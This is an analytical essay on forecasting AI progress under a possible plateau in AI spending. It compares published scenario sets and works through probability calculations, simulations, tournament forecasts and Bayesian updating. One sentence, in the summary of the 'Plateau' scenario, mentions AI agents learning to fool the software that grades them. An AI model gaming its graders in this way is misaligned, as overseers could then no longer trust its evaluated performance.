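| Scenario | Where AI stalls | Effect on the economy | Probability |
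|---|---|---|---|
| The Damp Squib | around GPT-4's level | negligible; no company earns over $1 billion a year from AI | 10% |
| The Typical Cycle | somewhat above GPT-4 | similar to the internet or the smartphone | 40% |
| The Jetsons Pause | just short of human level | similar to the Industrial Revolution | 40% |
| The Future is Now | no stall before human level | a new AI-only economy gradually outgrows the old one | 10% |

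In the Damp Squib scenario, AI is too unreliable for serious work outside a few niches. Since nobody earns much from it, investment collapses and the technology stays at the same level for another decade or two. Educating Silicon wrote in 2024 that it was almost too late for this to happen.

In the Typical Cycle, developers fix the obvious faults of existing systems, and then progress stalls. AI helps with much office work, fully automates a few occupations and can handle chores such as planning a trip. Self-driving cars spread gradually. AI products account for more than $1 trillion of stock market value, but daily life changes no faster than in the preceding decades.

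In the Jetsons Pause, progress stays rapid until the next training run costs more than anyone will pay, and by then AI can do most of the work in most white-collar jobs. Institutions adapt slowly. Large companies hire fewer junior staff but seldom fire people, and the law still requires a doctor to sign a prescription and an accountant to sign an audit. Companies automate call centres within a decade, and driving, warehouse work and farm labour within 10 to 15 years. Work that needs more dexterity, such as construction and cooking, takes up to two or three decades to automate. Educating Silicon describes this as a very lucky outcome, because a lack of money would halt AI just before its most dangerous stage. The scenario requires funding to run out while AI is within a narrow range of capability.

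In the scenario called "The Future is Now", AI reaches human level before spending on compute stops growing. AI systems then advance science, including AI research, so progress depends much less on growing budgets. Chip factories, power plants and physical experiments still limit the speed of progress, and robots lag several years behind.

A stall in any of these scenarios leaves existing AI in use, because models are expensive to train but relatively cheap to run.

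However, the stalls have different causes. In the Damp Squib, investors leave because the product is poor, and in the Typical Cycle, the technology stops improving. The Jetsons Pause is the only scenario in which a shortage of money ends progress that would otherwise have continued. Evidence about budgets therefore helps a forecaster choose between the last two scenarios, but it is little help in predicting whether AI will reach a technical limit first. The set also leaves a wide gap between "a bit beyond the current level" and "just a little short of human level", and a stall in that gap would fit neither description well.

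### When the parts of a scenario come apart

Each of these scenarios fixes capability, economic effect and speed of adoption together. The Jetsons Pause, for instance, combines nearly complete automation of office tasks with AI that is poor at advancing knowledge on its own, which makes sense if research is harder than office work. None of the four scenarios describes the reverse, in which AI makes discoveries but remains an unreliable assistant. That could happen because developers improve AI fastest where a computer can check the answers, which covers much of mathematics and little of what a manager does. By 2026, AI was producing new mathematics but had not automated most office work.

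Adoption also doesn't always match capability. If courts held companies liable for every mistake their AI made, a system as good as the one in the Jetsons Pause might have no more economic effect than AI has in the Typical Cycle. A stock market threshold has the further problem that a bubble could satisfy it.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, deals with this by scoring each scenario separately on six scales from 1 to 5. The table shows three of the scales for four of its five scenarios.

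| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Labour displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 |

AI is equally capable in the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios, but businesses in Open Frontier use AI more and lay off more people because they can cheaply adapt models that anyone can download. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also share a capability score, but unemployment is stable in one and reaches recession levels in the other.

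The office treated displacement as part of adoption in an earlier version of the set, but separated the two after reviewers commented. It acknowledges that the scenarios still generally assume more capable AI will be used more widely. Scores are relative to what seems plausible for 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than mid-2026 systems.

AI's abilities can improve at different rates. Hobbs and colleagues rate AI on nine abilities, from language to robotics, where 5 is roughly human level. Their four main scenarios assume that the abilities keep improving at their current relative rates, and each scenario has two variants that drop this assumption. In "Forgetful AI", systems are creative and can carry out long tasks but cannot retain what they learn on the job. In "AI as a Narrow Tool", systems get better at solving problems in fields such as coding and mathematics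 but improve little elsewhere.

### Turning a scenario into numbers

Hobbs and colleagues also give each scenario a time horizon. They start with a 50% time horizon of 137 minutes on software tasks, doubling every seven months, and vary the doubling time across scenarios.

| Scenario | Assumption | Software tasks in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | the horizon doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours |
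| Progress Slows | each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | doublings keep taking seven months | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | over a month |

The paper counts a month as 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, so its days are 24-hour days, not working days. A 24-day task is therefore 576 hours of work, or about three and a half months of full-time work for one person. METR's one-month milestone is 167 hours, so comparing it with the scenario requires converting the units first.

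The lowest scenario was out of date almost immediately. The paper uses evidence up to October 2025, and METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released the following month, was already 5.3 hours. A stall has to start from the current level of capability, so forecasters need to update the lowest scenario as that level rises, even when nothing else changes.

The fast case depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling is 10% faster than the last, a figure Hobbs and colleagues call relatively arbitrary. At 30%, AI would reach the level of the Progress Accelerates scenario in 2027. At 3% it would do so in 2034, and with no acceleration, in 2037.

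### How other sets handle a shortage of money

In the OECD set, falling investment is one of several possible causes of a stall, alongside technical limits, public caution and government policy, and progress could stall even if investment stayed high. The Government Office for Science includes a market correction in 2028 in both of its slow scenarios, but as an event within the story. Neither set shows what a spending plateau would do by itself.

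*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios with two endings each. The published version arranges the scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer or many lead it, though the think tank describes their placement as approximate.

The Centre for Future Generations listed 25 factors and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI could make AI research at least three times as fast. Nine questions have 2⁹, or 512, combinations of answers. The Centre discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. For example, it ruled out an all-out race between the United States and China without automated AI research, which alone removed a quarter of the combinations. It then grouped the rest into about ten stories.

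A policy exercise can sensibly discard irrelevant futures, but its scenarios then do not cover every possible future. The centre considered assigning probabilities to the scenarios but decided against it.

A global economic crisis was among the 25 factors but not the final nine, because it would affect AI mainly by making other things more or less likely. Instead, a shortage of money is part of the background to one scenario, Plateau. In that scenario, developers run out of good training data, AI agents learn to fool the software that grades them, and businesses adopt AI slowly. Investors, already worried about a trade war, stop paying for larger data centres.

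In 2027 the leading company tries one last training run, with five times as much compute as was used to train any public model. In one ending the run achieves little, AI shares crash and developers turn to small, cheap models. In the other it produces a much more reliable agent. A rival soon releases a comparable model for anyone to download, and criminals use it for a wave of cyberattacks.

Because technical limits and a loss of funding arrive together in Plateau, a reader cannot tell how much each contributes to the slowdown. If developers had run out of money but not data, better algorithms might have kept progress going. Spending in Plateau also keeps growing at first. The largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year, while a flat budget would buy only about 1.4 times as much compute each year as the year before. In the centre's fastest scenario, the largest run initially grows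 3.5-fold a year. Growth then fades in both scenarios, but faster in Plateau.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates how many notable models regulators would cover if they set a threshold at a given amount of training compute. It uses investment as one of the inputs that define its scenarios.

| Case | Cost of the largest training system in 2030 | Models that year with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | Notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 |
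|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | 528 |

In the conservative case, developers finish the data centres already under construction, AI progress disappoints, and investment levels off. This plateau comes early, since the scenario's figure of $30 billion is close to what Nesov expected the largest system of 2026 to cost.

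These cases are points along a range, so dividing 100% probability among them would make no sense. The conservative case also assumes that only one or two developers keep investing at that level. Epoch AI concedes that this combination is not necessarily likely, but it gives the lowest count. The projection leaves out algorithmic progress, so it cannot show how capable the models would be.

Epoch AI checked whether the cases were physically possible. An earlier draft had $300 billion in the median case and $2 trillion in the aggressive one, but the staff cut these figures after adding up the electricity that all the training runs would need. After the cuts, the aggressive case still needs about 700 gigawatts for training in 2030, while Epoch AI expected all AI data centres together to have around 100 that year.

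### A grid from two questions

A simpler method is to choose two questions and build a scenario from each combination of answers. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) does this with AI progress and workers' readiness. For a spending plateau, the two most useful questions are when it begins and how much algorithmic progress depends on growing compute.

Each question needs a precise boundary so that its answers don't overlap. For example, a plateau could count as early if yearly spending on AI compute stops growing before 2029, and late otherwise, including if it never stops. Algorithms could count as weakly dependent on compute if their efficiency would at least double each year on a flat budget, and strongly dependent otherwise. Every future then belongs to exactly one of four cells.

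The table gives one example for each cell. The early plateau starts at the beginning of 2028 and the late one at the beginning of 2030. Until then, spending doubles every year and the other inputs grow as in the running example. Afterwards, algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year if a quarter of algorithmic progress depends on compute growth (weak dependence), and 1.5-fold a year if nine tenths does (strong dependence).

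The 50% time horizon starts at 40 hours at the end of November 2026 and doubles every seven months until the plateau. Its growth rate then falls in proportion to that of effective compute. The last column uses the 80% horizon of 16 minutes that Naam derived for work inside OpenAI, which is assumed to grow at the same rate as the 50% horizon.

| Future | Horizon when the plateau begins | Doubling time afterwards | Growth of effective compute, 2028 to 2035 | One-year tasks like METR's, at 50% | One-month tasks in ordinary work, at 80% |
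|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early plateau, weak dependence | 145 hours | 12 months | 6,300-fold | late 2031 | 2035 |
| Early plateau, strong dependence | 145 hours | 19 months | 220-fold | early 2034 | end of 2039 |
| Late plateau, weak dependence | 1,560 hours | 12 months | 37,000-fold | spring 2030 | end of 2033 |
| Late plateau, strong dependence | 1,560 hours | 19 months | 3,300-fold | summer 2030 | 2036 |

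The date of the plateau matters most for milestones that are already close. If the plateau comes late, AI has almost reached one-year tasks before spending levels off, so the degree to which algorithmic progress depends on compute changes the date of that milestone by only a few months. For more distant milestones, this dependence matters more than the plateau date. During 2033, AI in the scenario with an early plateau and weak dependence overtakes AI in the scenario with a late plateau and strong dependence. The ranking of the four scenarios from slow to fast therefore depends on the year or task being compared.

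Scenarios with a late plateau need a check like Epoch AI's. If total spending would otherwise level off at $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion a year, two more doublings would bring it to $4 trillion to $6 trillion. That much spending is extreme but conceivable if AI earns enough. Doubling until 2032 would bring it to at least $16 trillion, so a plateau that late would require much slower growth before then.

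The grid doesn't distinguish between algorithms that need little compute and AI researchers who make up for the missing compute. If AI labour kept efficiency doubling every year on a flat budget, that future would still count as weak dependence. A third question could separate the two cases, but it would raise the number of futures from four to eight, and a fourth question, about adoption, would raise it to sixteen.

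Budgets will eventually answer the first question. Until a leading developer has a flat budget, forecasters can answer the second only from indirect evidence.

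## How probabilities are assigned and justified

The four futures in the grid have dates but no probabilities. A forecaster can supply them by treating the future as a race between AI progress and the money. Effective compute grows quickly until spending levels off and slowly afterwards, and the capability of interest lies at some unknown distance. The chance that AI reaches it by a given date is

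P(before the plateau) + P(not before the plateau) × P(after the plateau, if not before)

### A worked example

Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that AI able to do AI research without human help requires somewhere from today's effective compute to 10 billion times as much. This threshold is 0 to 10 factors of ten above today's level, and the forecaster considers every distance in that range equally likely. Each tenfold increase in effective compute then adds 10 percentage points to the probability that AI has crossed the threshold.

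For three years, compute grows 3.5-fold and algorithms improve sixfold each year, so effective compute grows 21-fold a year, or about 1.3 orders of magnitude. Spending then levels off, and progress slows to a quarter of its earlier rate, as in the AI Futures Model after a halt in 2027.

| Period | Factors of ten gained | Chance that AI crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Three years before the plateau | 4.0 | 40% |
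| Next ten years | 3.3 | 33% |
| Later | the remaining 2.7 | 27% |

The 33% in the formula is the 60% chance of reaching the plateau without success multiplied by a 55% chance of success in the following ten years.

The probability assigned to each year falls abruptly at the plateau, from 13 percentage points to 3. If AI has not crossed the threshold after two years, it has an 18% chance of doing so in the third. If it still has not crossed after three years, its chance in the fourth is only 5.5%, even though it is closer to the threshold by then.

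The plateau delays the later dates in the forecast most. It moves the median date from just under four years away to about six, and the date by which AI is 90% likely to have succeeded from seven years away to 18. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project notes a similar effect in its own forecasts, where slower growth of compute and staff spreads the late outcomes over more years.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

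| Change to the example | Before the plateau | Next ten years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Plateau after two years | 26% | 33% | 41% |
| Plateau after five years | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| Algorithms improve twofold a year | 25% | 21% | 54% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 46% | 39% | 15% |
| Half speed after the plateau | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| A tenth of the speed after the plateau | 40% | 13% | 47% |
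| Threshold 0 to 5 factors of ten away | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Threshold 0 to 15 factors of ten away | 26% | 22% | 52% |
| Threshold probably near 5 (normal distribution, standard deviation 2) | 30% | 57% | 13% |

A quarter of the old speed is pessimistic for a spending plateau, because chips keep improving. Half speed is closer to the middle assumption about algorithms. At half speed, success within ten years of the plateau is certain, but only because the range stops at 10. The range is the hardest input to defend, and it affects the results as much as anything else in the table. Calling the values in the range "equally likely" is also a judgment, because spreading the probability evenly over years of research, or over doublings of the time horizon, would give different answers.

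### Simulations

A simulation runs the same race many times with different inputs. In 2023 Epoch AI published one for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Each run draws a value for every uncertain input. The probability for a given year is the share of runs in which, by that year,

algorithmic efficiency × spending × compute per dollar > compute required

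The simulation has a spending plateau built in. Each run draws a limit on the cost of one training run, with an 80% range from 0.0137% to 1.46% of world output, which at 2023 output is $16 billion to $1.7 trillion. Spending approaches the limit gradually:

spending = limit × (1 − e^(−trend ÷ limit))

Actual spending is at 63% of the limit when the old trend would have reached it, and at 86% when the trend would have reached twice the limit. Eventually, spending grows only as fast as the world economy.

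The result is a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The probability rises by about 8 percentage points a year up to 2030, 1.4 a year for the next two decades and 0.1 a year after that. This rise slows as in the worked example, but part of the slowdown comes from Epoch AI's additional assumption that algorithmic progress has a limit.

These percentages are less objective than they look. Epoch AI derived the compute requirement from how well a model must predict text before a human judge can no longer tell its scientific writing from an expert's. It polled its own staff to estimate how much text the judge would need, and to set several other inputs. A simulation is useful for making a forecaster's guesses consistent with one another, but they are still guesses. Epoch AI warns that the output is not its overall view, and that models which only extrapolate trends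 can overstate the chance of a very long wait.

### A forecasting tournament and Cotra's model

Panels of forecasters can estimate either a model's inputs or the final probability. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected both kinds of forecast in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests.

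In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into a model that Cotra built in 2020. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI from biological comparisons, such as the computation done by a brain over a lifetime or by evolution as a whole. Cotra then used forecasts of chip prices, spending and algorithms to estimate the year in which a developer could afford that much compute. Hadshar left the compute requirement unchanged and replaced the other inputs where the tournament had a comparable question.

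| Input or result | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that enough compute is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
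| Median date | 2050 | about 2090 |

The growth rate of spending made the most difference. By 2050, Cotra's rate turns $1 billion into about $1 trillion, although the model caps spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The superforecasters' rate turns $35 million into about $300 million. The gap is more than three factors of ten, far too much for their faster algorithmic progress to make up. (That forecast was for image recognition, where progress is probably easier than on AI in general.)

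Cotra started from what companies could pay for a training run. The largest companies had $50–100 billion in cash and could borrow several times that, so Cotra thought a $100 billion run was plausible by 2040. Many superforecasters instead multiplied current training costs by a modest factor. Some argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for years, or that growth was already slowing.

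Spending has since been much closer to Cotra's forecast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in 2024 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of these ranges gives a cost of $400–500 million, which is more than ten times the superforecasters' figure for that year and probably more than their growth rate implies for 2050. Even the lowest values give $130 million. Final training runs like this one took only about a tenth of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute that year, according to Epoch AI.

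Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion training run by 2025 was probably too high, but only by a factor of two or three. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and still puts the most expensive known run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. An older Epoch AI extrapolation projected that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027. Company budgets have grown faster. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023, less than a twentieth of what the company spent in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

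The same forecasts have a similar effect on Epoch AI's simulation. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* reports that using them moved the simulation's median date for transformative AI from 2036 to 2065 and cut the probability of its arrival by 2050 from 70% to 38%. Epoch AI later raised its own ranges for spending growth and algorithmic progress, among other changes, and the median moved earlier, to 2029.

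### Asking a panel directly

Hadshar's 20% differs from the superforecasters' own forecast. Asked directly, they gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070. With their inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance that enough compute for transformative AI is affordable by then. Part of the gap between these two figures comes from the survey's definition of transformative AI, which required world output to grow by more than 15% in a year, but most of the superforecasters would probably have rejected Cotra's model anyway.

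Their direct answers were also inconsistent, since they gave growth of that size a 3% chance by 2100, lower than their figure for 2070. Answers to such surveys depend heavily on wording. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports their answers to a different question, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists.

| Source | Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
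|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's simulation | enough effective compute for transformative AI | 57% | 85% | 91% |
| Cotra's model, Cotra's inputs | enough compute is affordable | 8% | 46% | 78% |
| Cotra's model, superforecasters' inputs | enough compute is affordable | 3% | 20% | 60% |
| Superforecasters, asked directly | Bostrom affirms general intelligence | 1% | 20.5% | 75% |
| Five AI experts, asked directly | Bostrom affirms general intelligence | 9% | 46% | 87% |

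Track records give limited help in choosing among these. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 tournament questions with known answers. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field 24.6%. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

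That is a good reason to discount the tournament's slow AI forecasts. But across all the questions, people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so someone's good short-term record is weak evidence that their forecast for 2050 is accurate. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, while individual forecasters failed to beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. Extrapolation does well as long as the trend lasts, which it doesn't when spending plateaus.

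### Why spending and difficulty are linked

Hadshar's exercise changes the spending forecast and keeps Cotra's threshold. This fairly tests how much the inputs matter, but it treats spending and the threshold as unrelated. Someone who believed transformative AI was as close as Cotra thought would probably also expect companies to spend more on it. Some tournament teams made this argument, noting that AI's effect on the economy could raise the spending ceiling arbitrarily high.

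Better models bring in money for more compute, so spending will probably keep growing for longer if the threshold is near than if it is far. A small change to the worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose that spending grows for either two or four more years. In one version, the two durations are equally likely wherever the threshold is. In the other, spending grows for four years if the threshold is within five factors of ten and for two years if it is further away.

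| Link between plateau and threshold | Before the plateau | Next ten years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Spending lasts longer if the threshold is near | 50% | 9% | 41% |

Both versions have the same average plateau date and the same range of thresholds. The link moves most of the middle column's probability to the two ends. A forecaster who ignores it will overestimate the chance that AI is slightly short of the threshold when spending levels off and reaches it a few years later.

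The link in the example is stronger than any real one, and other links have the opposite effect. Cotra pointed out that if the compute requirement is already low, better algorithms probably have less room to reduce it. Cotra also used different rates of algorithmic progress for different biological comparisons. A government might also restrict spending because AI was getting close to something dangerous.

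Simulations can include such links if their makers specify them. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* correlates the parameters for how fast AI improves at coding and at research taste. Partly for this reason, runs in which AI automates coding early tend to reach superintelligence quickly afterwards. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right, because a late breakthrough would come when developers had far more compute to exploit it. Epoch AI's simulation draws the spending limit and the compute requirement separately. A panel can capture the dependence if the organiser asks conditional questions, such as when spending would level off if AI still could not do a month's work unaided in 2029.

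### The probabilities of February 2024

Educating Silicon assigns probabilities to its four scenarios by judgement alone (10%, 40%, 40% and 10%, in order from the earliest stall to human-level AI). A short comment explains why each scenario is plausible, but the essay does not derive the numbers.

The probabilities in Educating Silicon do not fit its comments very well. Educating Silicon considered the lowest scenario almost impossible by then, yet gave it 10%, the same as human-level AI, which it said "seems possible". The 40% for a stall just short of human level is harder to defend because that range of capability is so narrow.

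If developers gain four factors of ten before the money runs out, as in the worked example, and "just short" means within one more factor of ten, then the essay's probabilities are 10% that the threshold lies somewhere in the first four factors of ten and 40% that it lies in the fifth. That makes the fifth 16 times as likely to contain the threshold as each of the first four, on average. A wider band would reduce the ratio, but it would no longer be narrow. Justifying these probabilities would require some reason for human-level AI to lie just beyond what developers can afford. The link between capability and spending suggests the opposite, because AI that could do most office work would attract much more money.

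The 10% probability of human-level AI could still have been reasonable for someone who thought the threshold was very far away. But that person should have given most of the remaining probability to a stall well below human level. Informal probabilities are worth publishing partly because readers can check them for such conflicts.

### Adjusting a model's output

Forecasts based on the AI Futures Model combine simulation with judgement. In December 2025 the model gave Lifland a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. Lifland moved the median to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, because training data might run short, which the model does not represent separately, and because the model probably contains undiscovered mistakes. Lifland had made the same kind of correction to the same group's previous model, moving its date for a similar milestone from December 2028 to 2030,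 and later thought 2030 looked more accurate.

Kokotajlo moved the model's median from 2029 to 2030 and widened the distribution in both directions, leaving a 9% chance of very rapid change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no general AI even by 2050. Kokotajlo's intuition and some private information suggested an earlier date than the model's. But Kokotajlo distrusted that intuition, suspected that the recent acceleration came from a temporary expansion of reinforcement learning, and wanted to be cautious.

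*Judgmental adjustments*, from OTexts' online forecasting textbook, recommends making corrections like these only when the forecaster has important information that the model lacks, and documenting the reason. Large adjustments tend to improve forecasts, while small ones often make them worse, presumably because people make small ones for weak reasons. This evidence comes from ordinary statistical forecasting, where outcomes arrive quickly, so it may not fully apply to AI.

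Lifland's point about data passes the test because the model assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, and there are specific reasons to doubt that. The size of the correction is still a guess, because Lifland does not calculate how many months a data shortage would delay progress.

Unknown mistakes are a weaker reason for a later date. They clearly justify a wider distribution, but they justify a later median only if mistakes tend to make such models predict progress that is too fast. The previous model did err in that direction by leaving out experiment compute and handling diminishing returns badly, and fixing these problems contributed to a later forecast. But one earlier model is a short track record, and forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress.

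Caution is a poor reason to adjust a probability. Predicting a later date is cautious for someone worried about exaggerating, but not for someone who has to prepare for the event. Forecasters can account for the consequences of being wrong when they decide what to do, without changing what they think will happen.

Within about three months, new evidence had led both authors to move their medians earlier than the dates the model had given before any adjustment, as reported in *Q1 2026 timelines update*. This does not prove that the adjustments were mistakes, since the authors also changed the model's inputs. In August, Kokotajlo adjusted the model's date by only one month because several ways of calculating it had given similar answers. Lifland still moved it later, for the same two reasons as before. Another author lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%,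 mainly because 70% seemed too confident.

The corrections to the model's output are partly arbitrary, but so are many of the model's inputs, and leaving the output uncorrected would mean assuming that nothing relevant was left out of the model. Publishing both the model's date and the corrected date at least lets readers check later whether the corrections improved the forecast.

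## How forecasts should change as evidence arrives

Forecasters use Bayes' rule to work out how much new evidence should change a probability. They start with the probability they gave a hypothesis before seeing the evidence (the prior), then estimate how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI capabilities will stall in the next few years, and then AI shares crash. The forecaster thinks a crash had a 60% chance of happening if AI is about to stall and a 30% chance if it is not, since shares also fall for other reasons. The new probability of a stall, the posterior, is

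(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.18 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 46%

A stall is now much more likely, but its probability is still below 50%. If the same period had passed without a crash, the probability would have fallen to 20%.

The average of the two posteriors, weighted by the chances of a crash (39%) and of no crash (61%), is 30%, the same as the prior. So a forecaster who expects the next evidence to raise or lower a probability should move it that way now. Kokotajlo didn't quite do this in December 2025. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo planned to revisit the forecast within about three months and already expected to move it earlier.

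### What a crash reveals and what it causes

The 46% is right only for someone who knows nothing about why shares fell. Suppose the 60% and 30% break down by cause as follows.

| Cause of the crash | Chance if AI is about to stall | Chance if it is not | Probability of a stall after the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointing AI products | 40% | 10% | 63% |
| Interest rates or a war | 20% | 20% | 30% |
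| Unknown | 60% | 30% | 46% |

A crash doubles the estimated probability of a stall if it follows disappointing products, but leaves the estimate unchanged if it follows a rise in interest rates, because that kind of crash is equally likely whether or not a stall is coming.

In October 2025, forum users debated whether a burst AI bubble should change forecasts of artificial general intelligence. The sceptic who raised the question thought that share prices depended on AI making workers much more productive, which had not happened, so a crash should make enthusiasts reconsider. Another participant replied that money matters as an input to AI development and as a signal of what investors believe, but that the signal is noisy because shares could fall over rare-earth exports, trouble in Taiwan or one struggling company giving up. This participant would trust direct information about the models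 more, and added that anyone who moves a forecast later after a crash should move it earlier after a boom.

The preference for direct information seems right, and it also avoids double counting. If AI revenue disappoints and share prices crash as a result, a forecaster who updates fully on both counts the same bad news twice.

Money is an input to AI progress, so a loss of funding matters whatever caused the crash. Higher interest rates are not evidence about how hard it is to build human-level AI, but they can bring the spending plateau forward. In the earlier example, moving the plateau from three years away to two cut the chance of reaching human-level AI before it from 40% to 26%, with no change in beliefs about the technology. The sell-off of autumn 2026, which analysts blamed largely on financing, is mainly a reason to expect an earlier plateau.

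### Why a slowdown would take years to show

A reader told the writer Benjamin Todd that a burst bubble would slow AI more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet, because AI progress depends on growing investment and a growing workforce. Todd replied that shares can crash without much effect on investment, and that past investment has already "baked in" a lot of compute growth. He added that cuts might take a couple of years to have an effect, and by then new advances might have attracted more money. The reader then thought a downward spiral of lower investment and weaker AI was less likely. Todd conceded that his argument had weakened somewhat as companies paid for more of their data centres with debt.

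Anthropic's contracts show how much compute it has already ordered. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. That averages about $108 billion a year, compared with roughly $40 billion a year at Anthropic's spending rate in the third quarter of 2026. But $108 billion is more than the company's current yearly revenue, so a bad enough crash could stop some of this compute from arriving.

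AI progress also lags behind compute. One reader of *Slowdown After 2028* replied to Nesov that if compute growth slows sharply by 2029, AI progress will not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. Developers need time to learn to use much larger training runs, and research on a fixed stock of compute reaches diminishing returns gradually. The reader guessed, with low confidence, that if compute and hiring both stopped growing, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow by half. The rough arithmetic behind the AI Futures Model gives about four years if hiring continues.

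Because the delays add up, a cut in capital spending at the start of 2028 might slow compute growth around 2030 and visibly slow AI progress around 2032 or 2033.

Continued progress just after a plateau begins is therefore weak evidence that compute doesn't matter. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% probability that progress depends strongly on compute growth. A year into the plateau, normal-looking progress might have an 80% chance if the dependence is strong and a 90% chance if it is weak, so seeing it lowers the forecaster's probability only from 50% to 47%. After three years, those chances might be 20% and 70%, and seeing normal-looking progress would lower the probability from 50% to 22%.

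Quiet periods are also easy to overinterpret. If developers release a record-setting model every three months on average, at irregular times, six months will pass without one about 14% of the time. If the pace had halved, the chance would be 37%. A forecaster who had given such a slowdown a 10% probability should raise it to 23% after a quiet half-year. If the quiet half-year immediately follows a crash, a shortage of compute is an unlikely cause, because the chips ordered before the crash are still arriving.

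### Which indicators to watch

Since capabilities respond so late, forecasters also need to watch things that change earlier.

| Indicator | What it would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | when the plateau begins, and roughly how much compute will arrive two years later | rises when chips and memory get dearer |
| AI revenue | whether customers find AI useful, and whether spending can continue | accounting differs between companies |
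| Time horizons | whether AI can do longer tasks | the best models outgrow the tasks |
| Measured coding speed-up | whether AI labour could make up for missing compute | staff misjudge their own productivity |
| Size of training runs | whether progress still comes from scale | developers seldom publish it |

Spending, time horizons and the coding speed-up are more useful together than separately. If spending levels off and time horizons keep growing, AI labour may be replacing the missing compute, in which case the coding speed-up should be rising too. If it isn't, the growth more likely comes from better algorithms found by people, or from compute still arriving from orders placed earlier.

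The size of training runs illustrates why forecasts need more than one indicator. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) guessed, but were very unsure, that no leading company had yet done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which had been released a year earlier. A forecaster who looked only at the size of training runs would have expected progress to stall.

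In December 2025, Kokotajlo listed observations that would change the forecast. If benchmark trends held or sped up, the date would move earlier, though Kokotajlo thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. Better data on coding speed-up could move the date either way. AI revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would be evidence for an earlier date, while growth of twofold or less would be evidence for a later one.

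Growth in time horizons sped up. The trend in revenue is harder to work out. Companies usually report a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic had risen from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion by August. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's run rate at $50 billion. Adding Anthropic's run rate for the end of October gives the following total.

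| Company | Start of 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about $20 billion | $50 billion | 2.5-fold |
| Anthropic | $9 billion | $81 billion | 9-fold |
| Both | about $30 billion | $131 billion | 4.4-fold |

Revenue passed the fourfold mark two months before the deadline, although OpenAI's revenue alone would not have. By Kokotajlo's test, the forecast should therefore move earlier.

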